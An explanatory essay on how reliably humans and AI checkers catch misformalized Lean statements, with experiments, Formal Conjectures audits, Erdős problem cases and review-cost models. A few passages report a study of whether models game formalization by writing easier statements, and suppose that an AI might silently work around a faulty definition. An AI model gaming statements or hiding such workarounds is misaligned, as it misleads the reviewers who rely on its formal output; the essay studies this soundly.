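This distinction matters for theorems because an incorrect assertion is like a false theorem, while one that accepts too much is like a theorem that is too easy, which no failed proof will expose. Participants also rated how completely each assertion described the function. For the correct assertions, these ratings had a correlation of just 0.18 with an independent measure of how many bugs the assertion could detect. Kaufman and Murali take this as a sign that programmers have some intuition for completeness, but it is a weak one to rely on when the prover won't catch the mistake.

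Participants were faster when they wrongly accepted an assertion (97 seconds on average) than when they correctly rejected one (123 seconds). In a smaller study, ten programmers explained their reasoning aloud. They did best where they could compare the assertion with the description clause by clause. They did worst when they relied on intuition, giving a wrong answer in seven of 12 cases.

AI-written explanations in plain English didn't improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of what the assertion required, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. Tools that ask people to check a translation could mislead them in the same way. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, which turns undergraduates' proofs into Lean and shows them a plain-language version of the result so they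 can check whether it matches what they meant.

A bias towards approval does the most damage here, because review is needed only when the statement is wrong. Suppose an AI system drafts 100 formal statements and ten are wrong. A reviewer who approves everything is right 90% of the time but catches none of the ten. A reviewer who performs like the Python programmers rejects about 23 of the good statements and catches about five of the bad ones. This reviewer approves about 72 statements, of which about five are wrong, so the error rate falls only from 10% to 7%.

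The two kinds of mistake also have different consequences. If the reviewer rejects a good statement, somebody spends some time checking it again, whereas a bad statement may not be checked again once the reviewer approves it.

Siu and colleagues suggest asking people which of several versions of a rule is right, rather than whether a single version is right, so that they can't answer "yes". Prasad, Austen and colleagues have built a tool that uses concrete examples to help users choose between versions.

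### What is known about experts

These error rates do not apply directly to Mathlib's reviewers, who know the mathematics, can discuss a definition for weeks, and can test it. Most participants in the capture-the-flag experiments came from the general public and learned the logic that day. The Python programmers had about two minutes per assertion and worked alone.

Testing probably makes a large difference. Faria, Trigo and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations*, give an example in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. A search function should return the position of x in a sorted list, or −1 if x isn't there. A weak specification says only that if the returned position is inside the list, x is at that position. This allows the answer 99 for a list of four numbers, even though it sounds reasonable. A test that searches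 for 1 in [1, 4, 4, 6] and expects position 0 exposes the problem, because Dafny's verifier checks the test using only the specification and can't derive the expected answer from it. In Mathlib, proofs of known facts such as ζ(2) = π²/6 serve as similar tests.

Having several reviewers also helps, but how much depends on how hard the fault is to spot. If each reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting a fault, the chance that at least one of five reviewers working separately will spot it is 97%. For the assertion about repeats, which 10% of programmers rejected, the chance is 41%. Five reviewers would also raise more false alarms, so a group needs a way to settle objections. A concrete counterexample does this well because the other reviewers can check it themselves.

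People with training seem to make fewer mistakes, but still a good number. In the 2021 survey, researchers misread 15% of formulas, compared with 23% for students. The symposium respondents misread 20%, though only 11 of the 24 claimed to know the finite version of the logic. Siu and colleagues also summarise older work on Z, a language for specifying software. Vinter and colleagues found that computer scientists trained in Z sometimes fell back on everyday habits of reasoning, and that years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training. In a study by Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, students on a verification course recognised 89% of Z's symbols but correctly interpreted only 63% of incomplete operations.

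Experience with formal logic may not be quite the right kind of expertise either. Siu told MIT News that even people who work on formal methods aren't really trained to check specifications the way the experiment required. Hurley and colleagues wonder whether lawyers or forensic accountants, who look for loopholes professionally, would do better.

For Lean, the closest thing to a measurement comes from building a benchmark. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), four experts with Lean research experience linked parts of an informal text to the corresponding parts of its formal version. A second expert then reviewed every item. The final links overlapped with the original ones by 81.9%, so the review changed a fair amount, even between experts. Some of the changes may have been matters of taste, and the second expert could see the first one's work, so this figure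 can't be read as an error rate.

Other studies use people as the standard for judging machines. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) compares an AI judge of Lean statements with human reviewers who work blind. In *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026), a human annotator's label, where there is one, determines whether a formal statement is counted as having the right meaning, though annotators can answer "unsure". Such studies can measure how often the AI judge disagrees with people, but not how often the people are wrong.

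Evidence from practice is mixed. Reviewers who knew the field let the mismatched statements into the frozen set from *Formal Conjectures*, but human readers noticed the missing condition in the Lean version of the Riemann hypothesis.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment that measures how many faults Mathlib's reviewers, or any comparable group, catch in a mix of sound and faulty Lean statements. Such a test would be fairly easy to run, because audits of benchmarks have already collected hundreds of real faults to use. Until someone runs one, nobody can quantify how reliable expert review of Lean statements is.

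## What machines can contribute to the review

A machine can't decide whether a statement means what somebody intended, but it can give the reviewer something easier to judge than a page of Lean, such as a counterexample or an English paraphrase. This helps because the people in the experiments often misread formulas, and rereading doesn't correct a misreading. A counterexample that the kernel has checked is valid even if the reviewer misreads the statement.

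### Test lemmas

A test lemma is a small statement about a new definition that should clearly be true if the definition is right. The reviewer gives an AI prover the definition and the lemma, and the prover returns a proof, a disproof or nothing.

An early definition in *Formal Conjectures* was meant to pick out the polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```
def Polynomial.HasOddCoeffs (f : Polynomial ℤ) : Prop :=
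  ∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)
```

Here `f.coeff i` is the coefficient of xⁱ. A natural test lemma, that x + 1 has odd coefficients, reveals an error that is easy to miss when reading the definition. The lemma is false because Lean gives every polynomial a coefficient for every power of x, and the coefficient of x² here is 0, which is even. No polynomial meets the definition, so any theorem about all polynomials with odd coefficients would have been vacuous. The corrected version checks only the powers up to the polynomial's degree.

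A badly chosen test would have missed this error. The coefficients of x + 2 are not all odd, so the faulty definition gives the correct result for it, but only because it rejects everything. A reviewer needs at least one example that should meet the definition and one that shouldn't.

Even that may not be enough. The same collection had a faulty definition of polynomial growth, a property of groups. The property depends on how many elements one can make by multiplying at most n members of a finite generating set or their inverses. The group has polynomial growth if, for some constants C and d, this count is at most C·nᵈ for every n ≥ 1. The first Lean version also included n = 0, where the count is 1 (the identity element) and the bound is 0 unless d = 0. This forced d to be 0, which limits the count to C, so only finite groups qualified. Testing the definition on a finite group would not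 have revealed the mistake, but testing it on the integers, the simplest infinite example, would have.

Some AI systems now write such tests as they go. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes one called Theo, which translates research papers into Lean. When a paper needs a concept that Mathlib lacks, Theo writes the definition and proves auxiliary lemmas about it before it attempts the main theorem. Test lemmas don't detect a fault in the theorem itself, such as a missing hypothesis, because such a fault can occur even when every definition is correct.

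### Theorems that pin a definition down

The best-known use of such tests was in the Liquid Tensor Experiment, a project that used Lean to verify a theorem by Dustin Clausen and Peter Scholze. The theorem is that certain Ext groups are all zero. Ext groups are algebraic objects that roughly measure the ways of building a larger object out of two given ones. After finishing in 2022, the team joked that they might have accidentally defined Ext to always be zero, which would have made the theorem trivial.

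To show that they hadn't, they added a folder of examples to the project. Commelin (2022), in *examples*, credits the idea to Adam Topaz. The Lean community's *Definitions in the liquid tensor experiment* explains the contents for mathematicians who barely know Lean. One example is a beginner's exercise:

Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) ≅ ℤ/n for n ≠ 0

where ℤ/n is the group of whole numbers modulo n. For n = 2 this group has two elements, so Ext is not always zero. The team also proved a universal property of Ext, which determines it up to isomorphism.

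The folder has theorems that determine the real numbers up to isomorphism. The first is that Lean's real numbers form an ordered field in which every nonempty set with an upper bound has a least upper bound. The next is that any other ordered field with this property is isomorphic to them. If this description had omitted least upper bounds, the rational numbers would also have fitted it, and the second theorem would have been false. A contradictory description would have made the first theorem false.

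A proof supports a definition to the extent that a wrong definition would have made the theorem false. The main liquid tensor theorem is therefore poor evidence about Ext, since the mistake the team worried about would only have made the theorem easier to prove. The exercise about ℤ/n is much better evidence, though far less interesting as mathematics. For the same reason, the proof of the classification of finite simple groups could expose definitions that were too narrow but not ones that were too broad.

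For example, suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that a definition is wrong. If half of all wrong definitions would pass a certain test, then passing it lowers that chance to about 5%. If 95% of them would pass, the chance falls only to about 9.5%.

Rute has proposed building a library of such characterising theorems for Mathlib's standard definitions, with AI filling in the proofs. Letting the AI choose the tests for its own definitions would be less useful, because if it has misread the source, it may write tests that its incorrect definitions pass.

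### Known cases and counterexamples

A reviewer can also test a whole statement by giving the prover a special case with a known answer. *Formal Conjectures* often lists settled cases next to an open conjecture. For example, the Hadamard conjecture is that for every k there is a square matrix with 4k rows, whose entries are all 1 or −1 and whose rows are all perpendicular to each other. Mathematicians have proved this for k up to 166. If a prover disproved the Lean version of one of those cases, something in the definitions would have to be wrong.

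Proving a known case is weaker evidence than it seems, because this check is good at exposing false statements but often misses those that are too easy or vacuous. A special case of a theorem that is too easy may also be too easy, and a special case of a vacuous theorem is always vacuous. In Karazoupis's altered version of Goldbach's conjecture, for example, a prover asked about n = 20 would succeed at once by answering 3 and 3.

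A counterexample search takes the full statement and returns either specific values that make it false or nothing. Alexeev's *Formalization of Erdős problems* describes several faults that the AI prover Aristotle exposed this way. In Erdős problem 480, someone had written `m ≠ 0` instead of `n ≠ 0`, and Aristotle's counterexample relied on this mistake and on one of Mathlib's junk values.

Problem 56 was more misleading because the formal statement and the intended one were both false, so anyone who looked only at the verdict would have missed the fault. Mathematicians had known since 1994 that the conjecture was false, from a counterexample with a parameter equal to 212. When Alexeev tried to formalize that proof, Aristotle found a trivial counterexample with parameters as small as 2, because the conjecture as stated lacked a hypothesis that its author had taken for granted. Alexeev added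 the hypothesis and formalized the 1994 proof, though he made an off-by-one error in the process.

If a statement is too easy, it may have no counterexample, and the only warning is a proof that comes suspiciously quickly. *OEIS Open* (2026), which tests AI provers on conjectures about integer sequences, expects faulty statements to be easier to resolve than sound ones. Faulty statements should therefore be more common among the problems that AI solves than in the collection as a whole. But human reviewers found no misformalizations in any of the 44 sequence conjectures that an earlier AI system had resolved. A language model had picked the candidates for being non-trivial and interesting, which may have kept some faulty ones out.

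### Contradictory hypotheses

A prover can test whether a theorem is vacuous by trying to derive a contradiction from the hypotheses alone. If it succeeds, the theorem is vacuous, and a person can trace the proof back to the lines that conflict. If it fails, either the hypotheses are consistent or the prover stopped too soon.

Jiang and colleagues recount that a method from 1965 will eventually find any contradiction in first-order logic, the standard logic of "for all" and "there exists". When there is no contradiction, though, the search may run forever. A cleverer method can't remove this limit, as a short argument shows:

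1. Take any computer program, and consider the hypothesis "this program never stops".
2. If the program does stop, one can prove it by writing out its run step by step, so the hypothesis leads to a contradiction.
3. If the program never stops, the hypothesis is true, and it leads to no contradiction so long as Lean's axioms are sound.
4. A procedure that could always tell whether hypotheses are contradictory could therefore tell whether any given program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

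The same argument applies to axioms. Gödel also proved that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, which is why the consistency proof for one of Lean's kernels needs an assumption about set theory.

The limit is less serious in practice than it sounds, because the contradictions in benchmark problems were mostly shallow, like a forgotten 0. A reviewer can also ask the AI for an example that meets every hypothesis, like the one in the game theory paper for `TrustedOracle`. Sometimes, however, the research question is whether such an example exists.

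Consistent hypotheses don't show that a statement is the intended one, either. The altered Goldbach conjecture is not the intended statement, but its hypotheses are consistent because any even number from 4 up satisfies them.

### Translating the statement back into English

Many reviewers would rather read English than Lean, and a language model can translate for them. But if the model has information about what the statement is supposed to mean, its translation may give that meaning instead of what the Lean means.

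*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by splitting the job between two models. One model receives only the formal text and describes it in English. The other compares this description with the original requirement, without access to the formal text. In one example, the requirement was to remove the front element of an array. The first model described the formal version as keeping "all elements except the last one", and the second model flagged the mismatch.

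They tested this on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four formal languages. Most of the faulty pairs were deliberate alterations of sound ones. They also included 1,029 rewrites that didn't change the meaning, so that a model couldn't score well just by noticing edits. The score is the average of the share of faithful texts that the method accepts and the share of faulty ones that it catches.

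| Method, on Lean statements | Score |
|---|---|
| One model compares both texts | 79.7% |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common mismatches | 83.2% |
| Blind translation, then comparison | 87.9% |

On Lean, the blind translation caught only 88.4% of faulty statements, compared with 95.9% for the single model with the list. Its overall score was still higher because it raised far fewer false alarms, accepting about 87% of faithful statements instead of about 70%. The simpler method did better for someone whose main worry is approving a bad statement. The planted faults were also fairly crude. Of the 665 faulty Lean statements, 293 just negated the original, so neither catch rate would necessarily hold for subtler mistakes.

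The advantage also depended on which model did the comparing. In a variant where the model could also see the formal text, the method gained up to 27 points with the weakest model and nothing with the strongest.

*FormalRx* (2026) warns that back-translation often misses errors because translating back can remove them. Ordinary translation has the same problem. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on operating manuals for farm machinery, summarises earlier studies in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" produced a perfect back-translation. In a study of 52 people who couldn't read the target language, seeing a back-translation made them more confident in their translations but didn't improve the translations.

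*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds another step. A model translates the English back into formal language, and a program tests whether the new formal text is equivalent to the first. If it isn't, a language model looks for the stage that went wrong. This removes the need to compare two English texts by eye, but it can still miss a systematic mistake. For example, Lean's value for the earlier formula b² − 4b + 5, with b a natural number, differs from the textbook's when b is 1, 2 or 3. The formula comes back in English as "b squared minus 4b plus 5", which the model may well translate into the same Lean text as before. The test would then pass even though both Lean texts are wrong.

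### Asking a model whether the texts match

A language model can help most directly by checking whether the source and the Lean code agree. Some services already rely on this. Palomar, a registry of finished Lean projects that Jiang and colleagues describe, uses comparator to check the proof against the formal statement and a model to check the formal statement against its description in words.

*Beyond Compilation* measured how well two models from different companies can together judge whether Lean translations are faithful. A translation passed if it compiled and both models graded its faithfulness at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of 59 translations by Aristotle, this rule gave the same verdict as the majority of three human reviewers 54 times, or 91.5%. The reviewers rejected two of the 46 translations that passed.

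Most of the translations were good to begin with, so the high agreement figure is less reassuring than it looks. The reviewers judged only six of the translations that compiled to be unfaithful, and the models caught four of them. One of the two they missed was debatable, since the reviewers split two to one over it. Six cases are far too few to estimate a catch rate, but they show that a high agreement figure can be a poor measure of how well models catch unfaithful translations.

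The models also raised false alarms, and raised more of them as the translations improved. GPT-5.2 rejected 54 translations by two newer models, but a further review found real errors in only four of them. A reviewer may start to ignore alarms if most of them are false.

Using one model to write the statement and another to check it helps only if the two models make different mistakes. In *Beyond Compilation*, Gemini also accepted 98.7% of the statements that GPT-5.2 accepted, but the paper cautions that this is not independent confirmation because the errors of different language models are correlated. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) tested AI systems on 303 logic problems and found no systematic cheating when one model wrote both the statement and the proof. Splitting these tasks into two stages changed where unfaithful statements arose but did not eliminate them, and the available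 detection methods missed some kinds.

The kernel can confirm a counterexample or a failed test lemma regardless of which model found it. A model's opinion that two texts match is useful mainly for deciding what a person should look at first, because the kernel can't check it.

### How Formal Conjectures combines them

*Formal Conjectures* uses nearly all these aids on a large scale. Its 7,559 statements consist of 1,642 open problems, 2,923 solved research problems, and 2,994 supporting statements. The supporting statements include 2,144 tests and 608 basic facts about new definitions (the project calls these facts API statements). Together, the tests and basic facts make up 36.4% of the collection, and about 98% of them have proofs.

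Every contribution must pass review by people who know both Lean and the relevant mathematics. Before the first release in May 2025, Mathlib maintainers and outside experts, including Buzzard and Rute, also audited the setup and the initial problems. Contributors wrote the early statements by hand, but most now use AI tools. Reviewers use language models to compare new statements with their sources, and the AI prover AlphaProof attempts them before they are added.

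AlphaProof and similar systems regularly try to prove and disprove statements across the collection. People who inspect the results mostly find misformalized statements. Each proof or disproof therefore serves as a check on the formalization, and the maintainers correct the statement if necessary.

This audit also misses faults. The frozen set of 100 problems had at least 14 mismatches, and four of the problems were unprovable as written. AlphaProof made ten attempts at each problem, at two levels of computing power, and disproved none of them. Earlier runs may already have removed the faults that were easy for AlphaProof to find.

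The project has fixed 291 misformalizations and sorts them by how far the fault lies from the person who wrote the Lean code. At the translation level, the source is correct and explicit, but the Lean code doesn't match it. At the underspecified level, the source is correct but leaves something for experts to fill in. At the source level, the printed problem differs from what its author intended.

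| Level | Kind of fault | Fixed | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | 9 (3%) | A misplaced bracket |
| Translation | Semantic | 103 (35%) | Forgetting that Lean's natural numbers include 0 |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | 140 (48%) | Leaving out a hypothesis that is in the source |
| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | 23 (8%) | The source means "for large enough N" but doesn't say so |
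| Source | Reporting | 15 (5%) | A later paper drops "at most" from a condition |
| Source | Mathematical | 1 (0.3%) | The source omits a bound, which makes the problem trivial |

About 87% of the fixes were at the translation level, where a person or a model can find the fault by comparing the Lean with the source. The other 39 faults can remain even after a perfect comparison. They may be undercounted, because a Lean expert who doesn't know the subject would struggle to spot them. The table covers only faults that somebody found and fixed, so it doesn't give the collection's error rate.

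Trying to write a problem in Lean can improve the original statement, as happened with Erdős problem 978. The question used to be whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, infinitely many of the values f(n) are (k − 2)-power-free, meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides them. Several attempts to formalize the question showed that it needed more conditions. If k is 3, for instance, then k − 2 is 1, so no prime may divide f(n). Only 1 and −1 have no prime divisors, and a polynomial of degree 3 takes each value at most three times.

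The question now requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two. It also requires that, for every prime p, some value f(n) is not divisible by pᵏ⁻². If pᵏ⁻² divided every value for some prime p, the answer would trivially be no.

### Erdős problem 124

In late November 2025, Alexeev ran Aristotle overnight on several open Erdős problems, and by morning it had solved number 124. Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* (2025) is typical of the excitement that followed. Accounts disagree about whether Aristotle exploited a flaw in the statement, partly because there were two oddities, one in the Lean version and one in the source.

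Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, the problem's page in the collection, now has two versions. The easier one starts with some whole numbers d₁, d₂, …, dᵣ, all different and at least 3, for which

1/(d₁ − 1) + 1/(d₂ − 1) + … + 1/(dᵣ − 1) ≥ 1

The bases 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every large enough number is a sum of at most one number for each base, where the number for base d has only the digits 0 and 1 in base d. With these bases, for example, 20 is 13 + 7, because 13 is 111 in base 3 and 7 is 10 in base 7.

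The answer is yes, and the argument is short. Suppose we list the powers of all the bases in order, counting 1 once for each base. For 3, 4 and 7 the list begins 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49. Each entry is at most one more than the sum of the entries before it, so every positive whole number is a sum of some of the entries, each used at most once. This works for any permitted bases because the powers of d that are less than x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1), and by the condition above, the total over all the bases is at least x − 1.

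In the harder version, the number for each base must also end in a certain number of zeros (at least one), and the bases must have no common factor. The number 13 is no longer allowed for base 3, because its last digit in base 3 is 1. The list loses its smallest powers, including every 1, so the totals fall short by a fixed amount and the short argument no longer works.

Aristotle solved the easier version. The page attributes that version to Erdős in 1997 and the harder one to a 1996 paper by Burr, Erdős, Graham and Li. Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, confirmed in the forum discussion *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025) that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the easier version in at least one source. He added that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version and miswritten it.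 Alexeev also thinks that Erdős probably intended a different formulation.

Aristotle's proof never used the unintended extra hypothesis in the Lean, so it didn't exploit that mistake. The problem was easy because of the wording Erdős had published. Nobody could have discovered this by comparing the Lean with the 1997 text, because the two agreed on this point. People noticed it because the proof was so short that they went back to the earlier paper.

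## How far human review can scale

The time a review takes depends on how many of the lines a formal statement rests on a qualified person still has to read and approve. A longer proof gives the computer more work but does not give the reviewer more to read. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof at home, his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, as he recounts on the Xena blog.

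### Three statements

The one-line statement of Fermat's Last Theorem uses only whole numbers, addition, powers and inequalities, all of which people vetted long ago. The proof is over five times the size of Mathlib. It contains 29,511 theorems and, by Anthropic's count, about 533,000 supporting lemmas, and it uses modular curves, Galois representations and other advanced objects. A mistake in the definition of one of these objects can't make the final theorem false, because the theorem's statement doesn't mention them and the kernel has checked every step of the proof.

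The agents reviewed one another's intermediate statements, usually before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. This saved effort, but the final theorem would have been just as trustworthy without the review.

Anyone who wants to present part of the proof as a result in its own right needs to read how the code states that part. The Fermat code contains deep theorems by Barry Mazur and Kenneth Ribet, but only in the special cases that the argument needs. Before announcing that Lean had verified Mazur's theorem, someone would have to read the theorem's statement in the code and all the definitions it depends on.

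Even the statement of the Hodge conjecture takes a lot of work to review. The conjecture is, roughly, that certain features of a shape defined by polynomial equations come from smaller shapes of the same kind inside it. Expressing "come from" in Lean requires the cycle class map, which assigns to each smaller shape an algebraic record of how it sits in the larger one. Mathlib doesn't have this map, so the statement depends on 10,000 or more lines of code that define it and the other missing concepts.

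The classification of finite simple groups can be stated in one sentence. Every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group on at least five symbols, a member of one of 16 families of Lie type, or one of the 26 sporadic groups. But a formal statement has to define all of these groups, including the Monster, the largest sporadic group, which has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), dozens of AI agents wrote the formal proof in 24 days. The statement's file imports over 250,000 lines from an AI-written library called Tau Ceti, and Buzzard counts about 5,600 of those lines as essential definitions.

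While translating the published proof, Axiom had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the literature, the most substantial of which concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Lean won't accept a proof until the prover deals with gaps like these, but nobody has to read the 5,600 lines. In November 2026, Buzzard knew of nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the sporadic groups among them.

### Hours of reading

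A simple model gives a rough cost:

hours = (unvetted lines ÷ lines read per hour) × number of readers

The table assumes 50 lines an hour and two readers.

| Statement | Lines of proof | Unvetted lines to read | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million | 1 | 0.04 |
| The Riemann hypothesis release | 17 million | about 20 | 0.8 |
| Classification of finite simple groups | 43.1 million | about 5,600 | 224 |
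| Hodge conjecture | statement only | over 10,000 | over 400 |

Nobody has measured how fast people can review Lean definitions, so 50 lines an hour is only an illustration. That rate may be too fast for dense mathematics. The Python programmers who judged one-line assertions spent about two minutes on each, or 30 an hour, and still missed half of the wrong ones. But some lines in any file are routine and may take less time.

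The estimated 224 hours is less than six weeks of full-time work for one person. Even if the true speed is several times slower, the review would still be small compared with the original proof, which took about 100 mathematicians and some 15,000 pages. So time alone doesn't explain why the definitions are still unread. The job needs people who know both Lean and the sporadic groups, and there can't be many of them.

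Review also brings little reward. In *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* (Cohn, 2026), the mathematician Henry Cohn writes that going carefully through AI-written mathematics is often awful, partly because the community gives less credit for following up on a discovery than for making it. Cohn is writing about proofs and solutions, but checking someone else's definitions is at least as thankless. Cohn expects these norms to change, perhaps quickly.

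The model also assumes that somebody has already picked out the right lines. Two people reading all 250,000 imported lines would need 10,000 hours, or about 45 times as long. In 2025, Rute wished for a tool to automatically list the definitions a statement depends on, and suggested stopping at common definitions about which people have proved many theorems. He also predicted that human review would become a bottleneck.

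### The chance that a fault survives

A long list of definitions also gives mistakes more places to hide. Suppose a statement rests on n new definitions, each with probability p of containing a fault, and a reader misses any given fault with probability m. A definition then keeps an undetected fault with probability pm. All n definitions escape this with probability (1 − pm)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one fault survives is

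1 − (1 − pm)ⁿ

Another illustrative case has n = 500, which would be about 11 lines per definition in the classification, with p = 0.01 and m = 0.3. If readers miss faults independently, two readers both miss a fault with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and each further reader multiplies this by 0.3.

| Independent readers | Chance that all miss a given fault | Chance that some fault survives | Hours for 5,600 lines |
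|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 78% | 112 |
| 2 | 9% | 36% | 224 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 13% | 336 |
| 4 | 0.8% | 4% | 448 |

After one reader checks a statement with a single new definition, the chance that a fault remains is 0.3%. If the statement has 500 definitions and the reader checks them with the same care, the chance rises to 78%.

In practice, readers' errors are correlated. Some faults are hard for everyone to spot, such as a missing condition that specialists take for granted. Readers with the same training tend to forget the same conventions, and a second reader who knows the first approved a file may check it less carefully. AI reviewers have a similar problem, since different language models make correlated errors.

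Suppose, for example, that all readers miss the same fifth of the faults, and that each independently misses 12.5% of the rest. A single reader's miss rate is still 30%, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But two readers together miss 21% of faults, rather than the 9% they would miss if all their misses were independent, and the chance that some fault survives falls only from 78% to 65%. Adding more readers of this kind never brings that chance below 63%.

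The second reader should be as different from the first as possible. A group theorist who barely knows Lean could work alongside a Lean expert, or a set of test lemmas could replace the second reader.

The model overstates the risk by treating every surviving fault as fatal. Some faults are harmless, and the existence of a proof rules out others, such as a definition that leaves a real sporadic group off the list. But the model may also understate the risk by assuming too low a fault rate. At least 14 of the 100 problems in the frozen set from *Formal Conjectures* had mismatches after review, a far higher rate than the 0.3% per definition assumed here for one reader. However, those were whole statements of open problems, and nobody had proved anything from most of them.

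### One library for everybody

Review takes less time per theorem if it is done once and the result is shared. If 100 later theorems use the same 5,600 lines, the 224 hours of review come to a little over two hours per theorem. Mathlib works like this, and *Introduction to Mathlib* (Rothgang, 2026) lists expert-audited definitions and statements among the library's values.

Some projects avoid the problem by sticking to what Mathlib can already express. The organisers of lean-eval, Lean's public benchmark of hard formalization problems, want problems that mostly use existing Mathlib definitions, "perhaps with a page or so of additional setup". They review new problems before accepting them, and comparator checks the solutions. Relying on existing definitions leaves reviewers less to read, but it excludes any subject whose basic definitions are not yet in Mathlib.

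Mathematicians disagree about how large that vocabulary is. Buzzard's group went through about 250 recent papers from the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, and noted the definitions that Mathlib lacked. In the forum discussion *O(1000) definitions for Annals* (Commelin, 2026), Buzzard listed about 100 that would cover most of the journal's papers from this decade. He estimated that essentially all of modern mathematics would require fewer than 1,000, allowing for other journals and supporting definitions.

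Others thought this estimate was much too low. Robin Carlier guessed that one item on the list, a modern form of K-theory, was at least a hundred difficult intermediate definitions away from Mathlib. Joseph Myers argued that modern mathematics would fill more than 100 graduate textbooks, each with more than 100 definitions of its own, for a total of at least 10,000. Buzzard then narrowed his claim to "key definitions", each of which might need several intermediate ones.

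Johan Commelin, who started the discussion, pointed out that concepts in a paper and definitions in Mathlib are different units. Mathlib had 124,201 definitions at the time, so if it needed only 1,000 more, it was already 99% complete. He felt it was closer to 10% or less. That would be possible if each concept in a paper corresponds to something like a thousand Mathlib definitions, many of them small.

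### Mathlib's reviewers

Rothgang reports that in August 2026 Mathlib had 770 contributors and 60 reviewers, of whom only the 28 maintainers could accept a contribution.

Writing a definition often takes less time than getting it into Mathlib. In the February discussion, Joël Riou offered to define the higher K-groups of rings within a few hours, but said that getting them into Mathlib might take much longer. Shreyas Srinivas had twice written a definition of flows on graphs, an undergraduate topic, but Mathlib still had none. Someone else's attempt was waiting as an open pull request (a proposed change that maintainers have yet to accept or reject).

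Some of the delay comes from standards beyond correctness. Mathlib's maintainers want one general definition of each concept, with proofs that the other common versions are equivalent. Those proofs make the definition more trustworthy, so skipping them to save time would remove some of the protection that review provides. *Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard et al., 2025) describes the maintainers' strategies for handling growth without overloading themselves.

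Ordinary software projects show how AI can lengthen a review queue. Andrew Lamb, who helps maintain Apache DataFusion, an open-source program for querying data, reports in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026* that the project had about 300 open pull requests in the summer and 500 by mid-October. The number of accounts making their first contribution each month more than tripled between June and October, and one account opened 12 pull requests in under three hours.

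Lamb says this is because creating a pull request now takes much less effort than reviewing one. He used to feel he owed every contributor a careful review, because the contribution was evidence of effort, but he could not keep this up. He still sees a lot of AI-generated code that is "correct" but solves the wrong problem, which is the software equivalent of a misformalization. DataFusion's numbers don't transfer to Mathlib, but the imbalance between creating and reviewing work exists there too. Anthropic's agents wrote the Fermat proof at about 49,000 lines an hour around the clock, roughly a thousand times the reading speed in the cost model.

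### Libraries that machines write and review

Tau Ceti is an attempt to build a Lean library without waiting for human reviewers. The Lean FRO is developing it with the Mathlib Initiative, which supports Mathlib. People write and review the roadmaps, which are plans for what the library should contain, and AI systems write all the Lean code. According to the two organisations' *Tau Ceti* page, AI systems also review the code, following human-written instructions to look for misformalizations, vacuous statements, and work that only moves a difficulty somewhere else. The project is also testing ways for people and AI judges to compare the quality of reviews.

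This puts people where they have the most influence per hour, but it leaves the definitions to machines. The project's page calls AI-written definitions "a priori, untrustworthy" and says the library will have to earn trust from there. The project's developers are working on tools for quickly auditing long chains of definitions, but they mainly expect trust to come from use, as people and AI systems prove more theorems about each definition and connect it to other parts of mathematics.

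Using a definition in proofs exposes some of its faults, but this check has the same limits as test lemmas. Proofs that need only finite groups, for example, will never reveal that a definition of polynomial growth excludes all infinite groups. An AI system might also work around a faulty definition without reporting it.

Much AI-written code is never used again. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), by seven formalization experts, describes what happened after the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize results on sphere packing in 8 and 24 dimensions. The people already working on the 8-dimensional case found that cleaning up the generated code was more trouble than it was worth, so they threw it away and redid the work, with plenty of help from AI. The seven experts think the Fermat code probably has little ongoing value either.

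A more promising case is the Stacks Project, a reference work on algebraic geometry of roughly 7,500 pages. In November 2026, Axiom released a Lean version of about 16 million lines, designed for reuse. According to Axiom's *The Stacks Project, formalized in Lean*, permanent tags link every Lean declaration to the matching passage in the original. These links should make review easier, since a reader can compare each definition with its source. Review also matters more here, because a mistake in a basic definition would affect every later statement that uses it.

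Independent work on the same objects can help too. *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean* (Höhn, 2026) constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves that each is simple and has the right number of elements. A wrong definition would be very unlikely to pass both tests. If someone proved that Höhn's groups are the same as Tau Ceti's, a fault could go undetected only if both versions shared it. The kernel could check that proof, so no one would have to compare the two sets of definitions line by line. The proof would not cover the other 11 sporadic groups, including the Monster, or most of the families of Lie type.

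### Sampling and priorities

Reviewers who can't read everything could read a random sample. This works poorly for certifying a single theorem, because one bad definition can spoil it. Suppose that 5 of 500 definitions are faulty and a reader checks 50 at random. The sample has only a 41% chance of containing any faulty ones. If the reader also misses 30% of the faults in the sample, the chance of finding one drops to about 30%.

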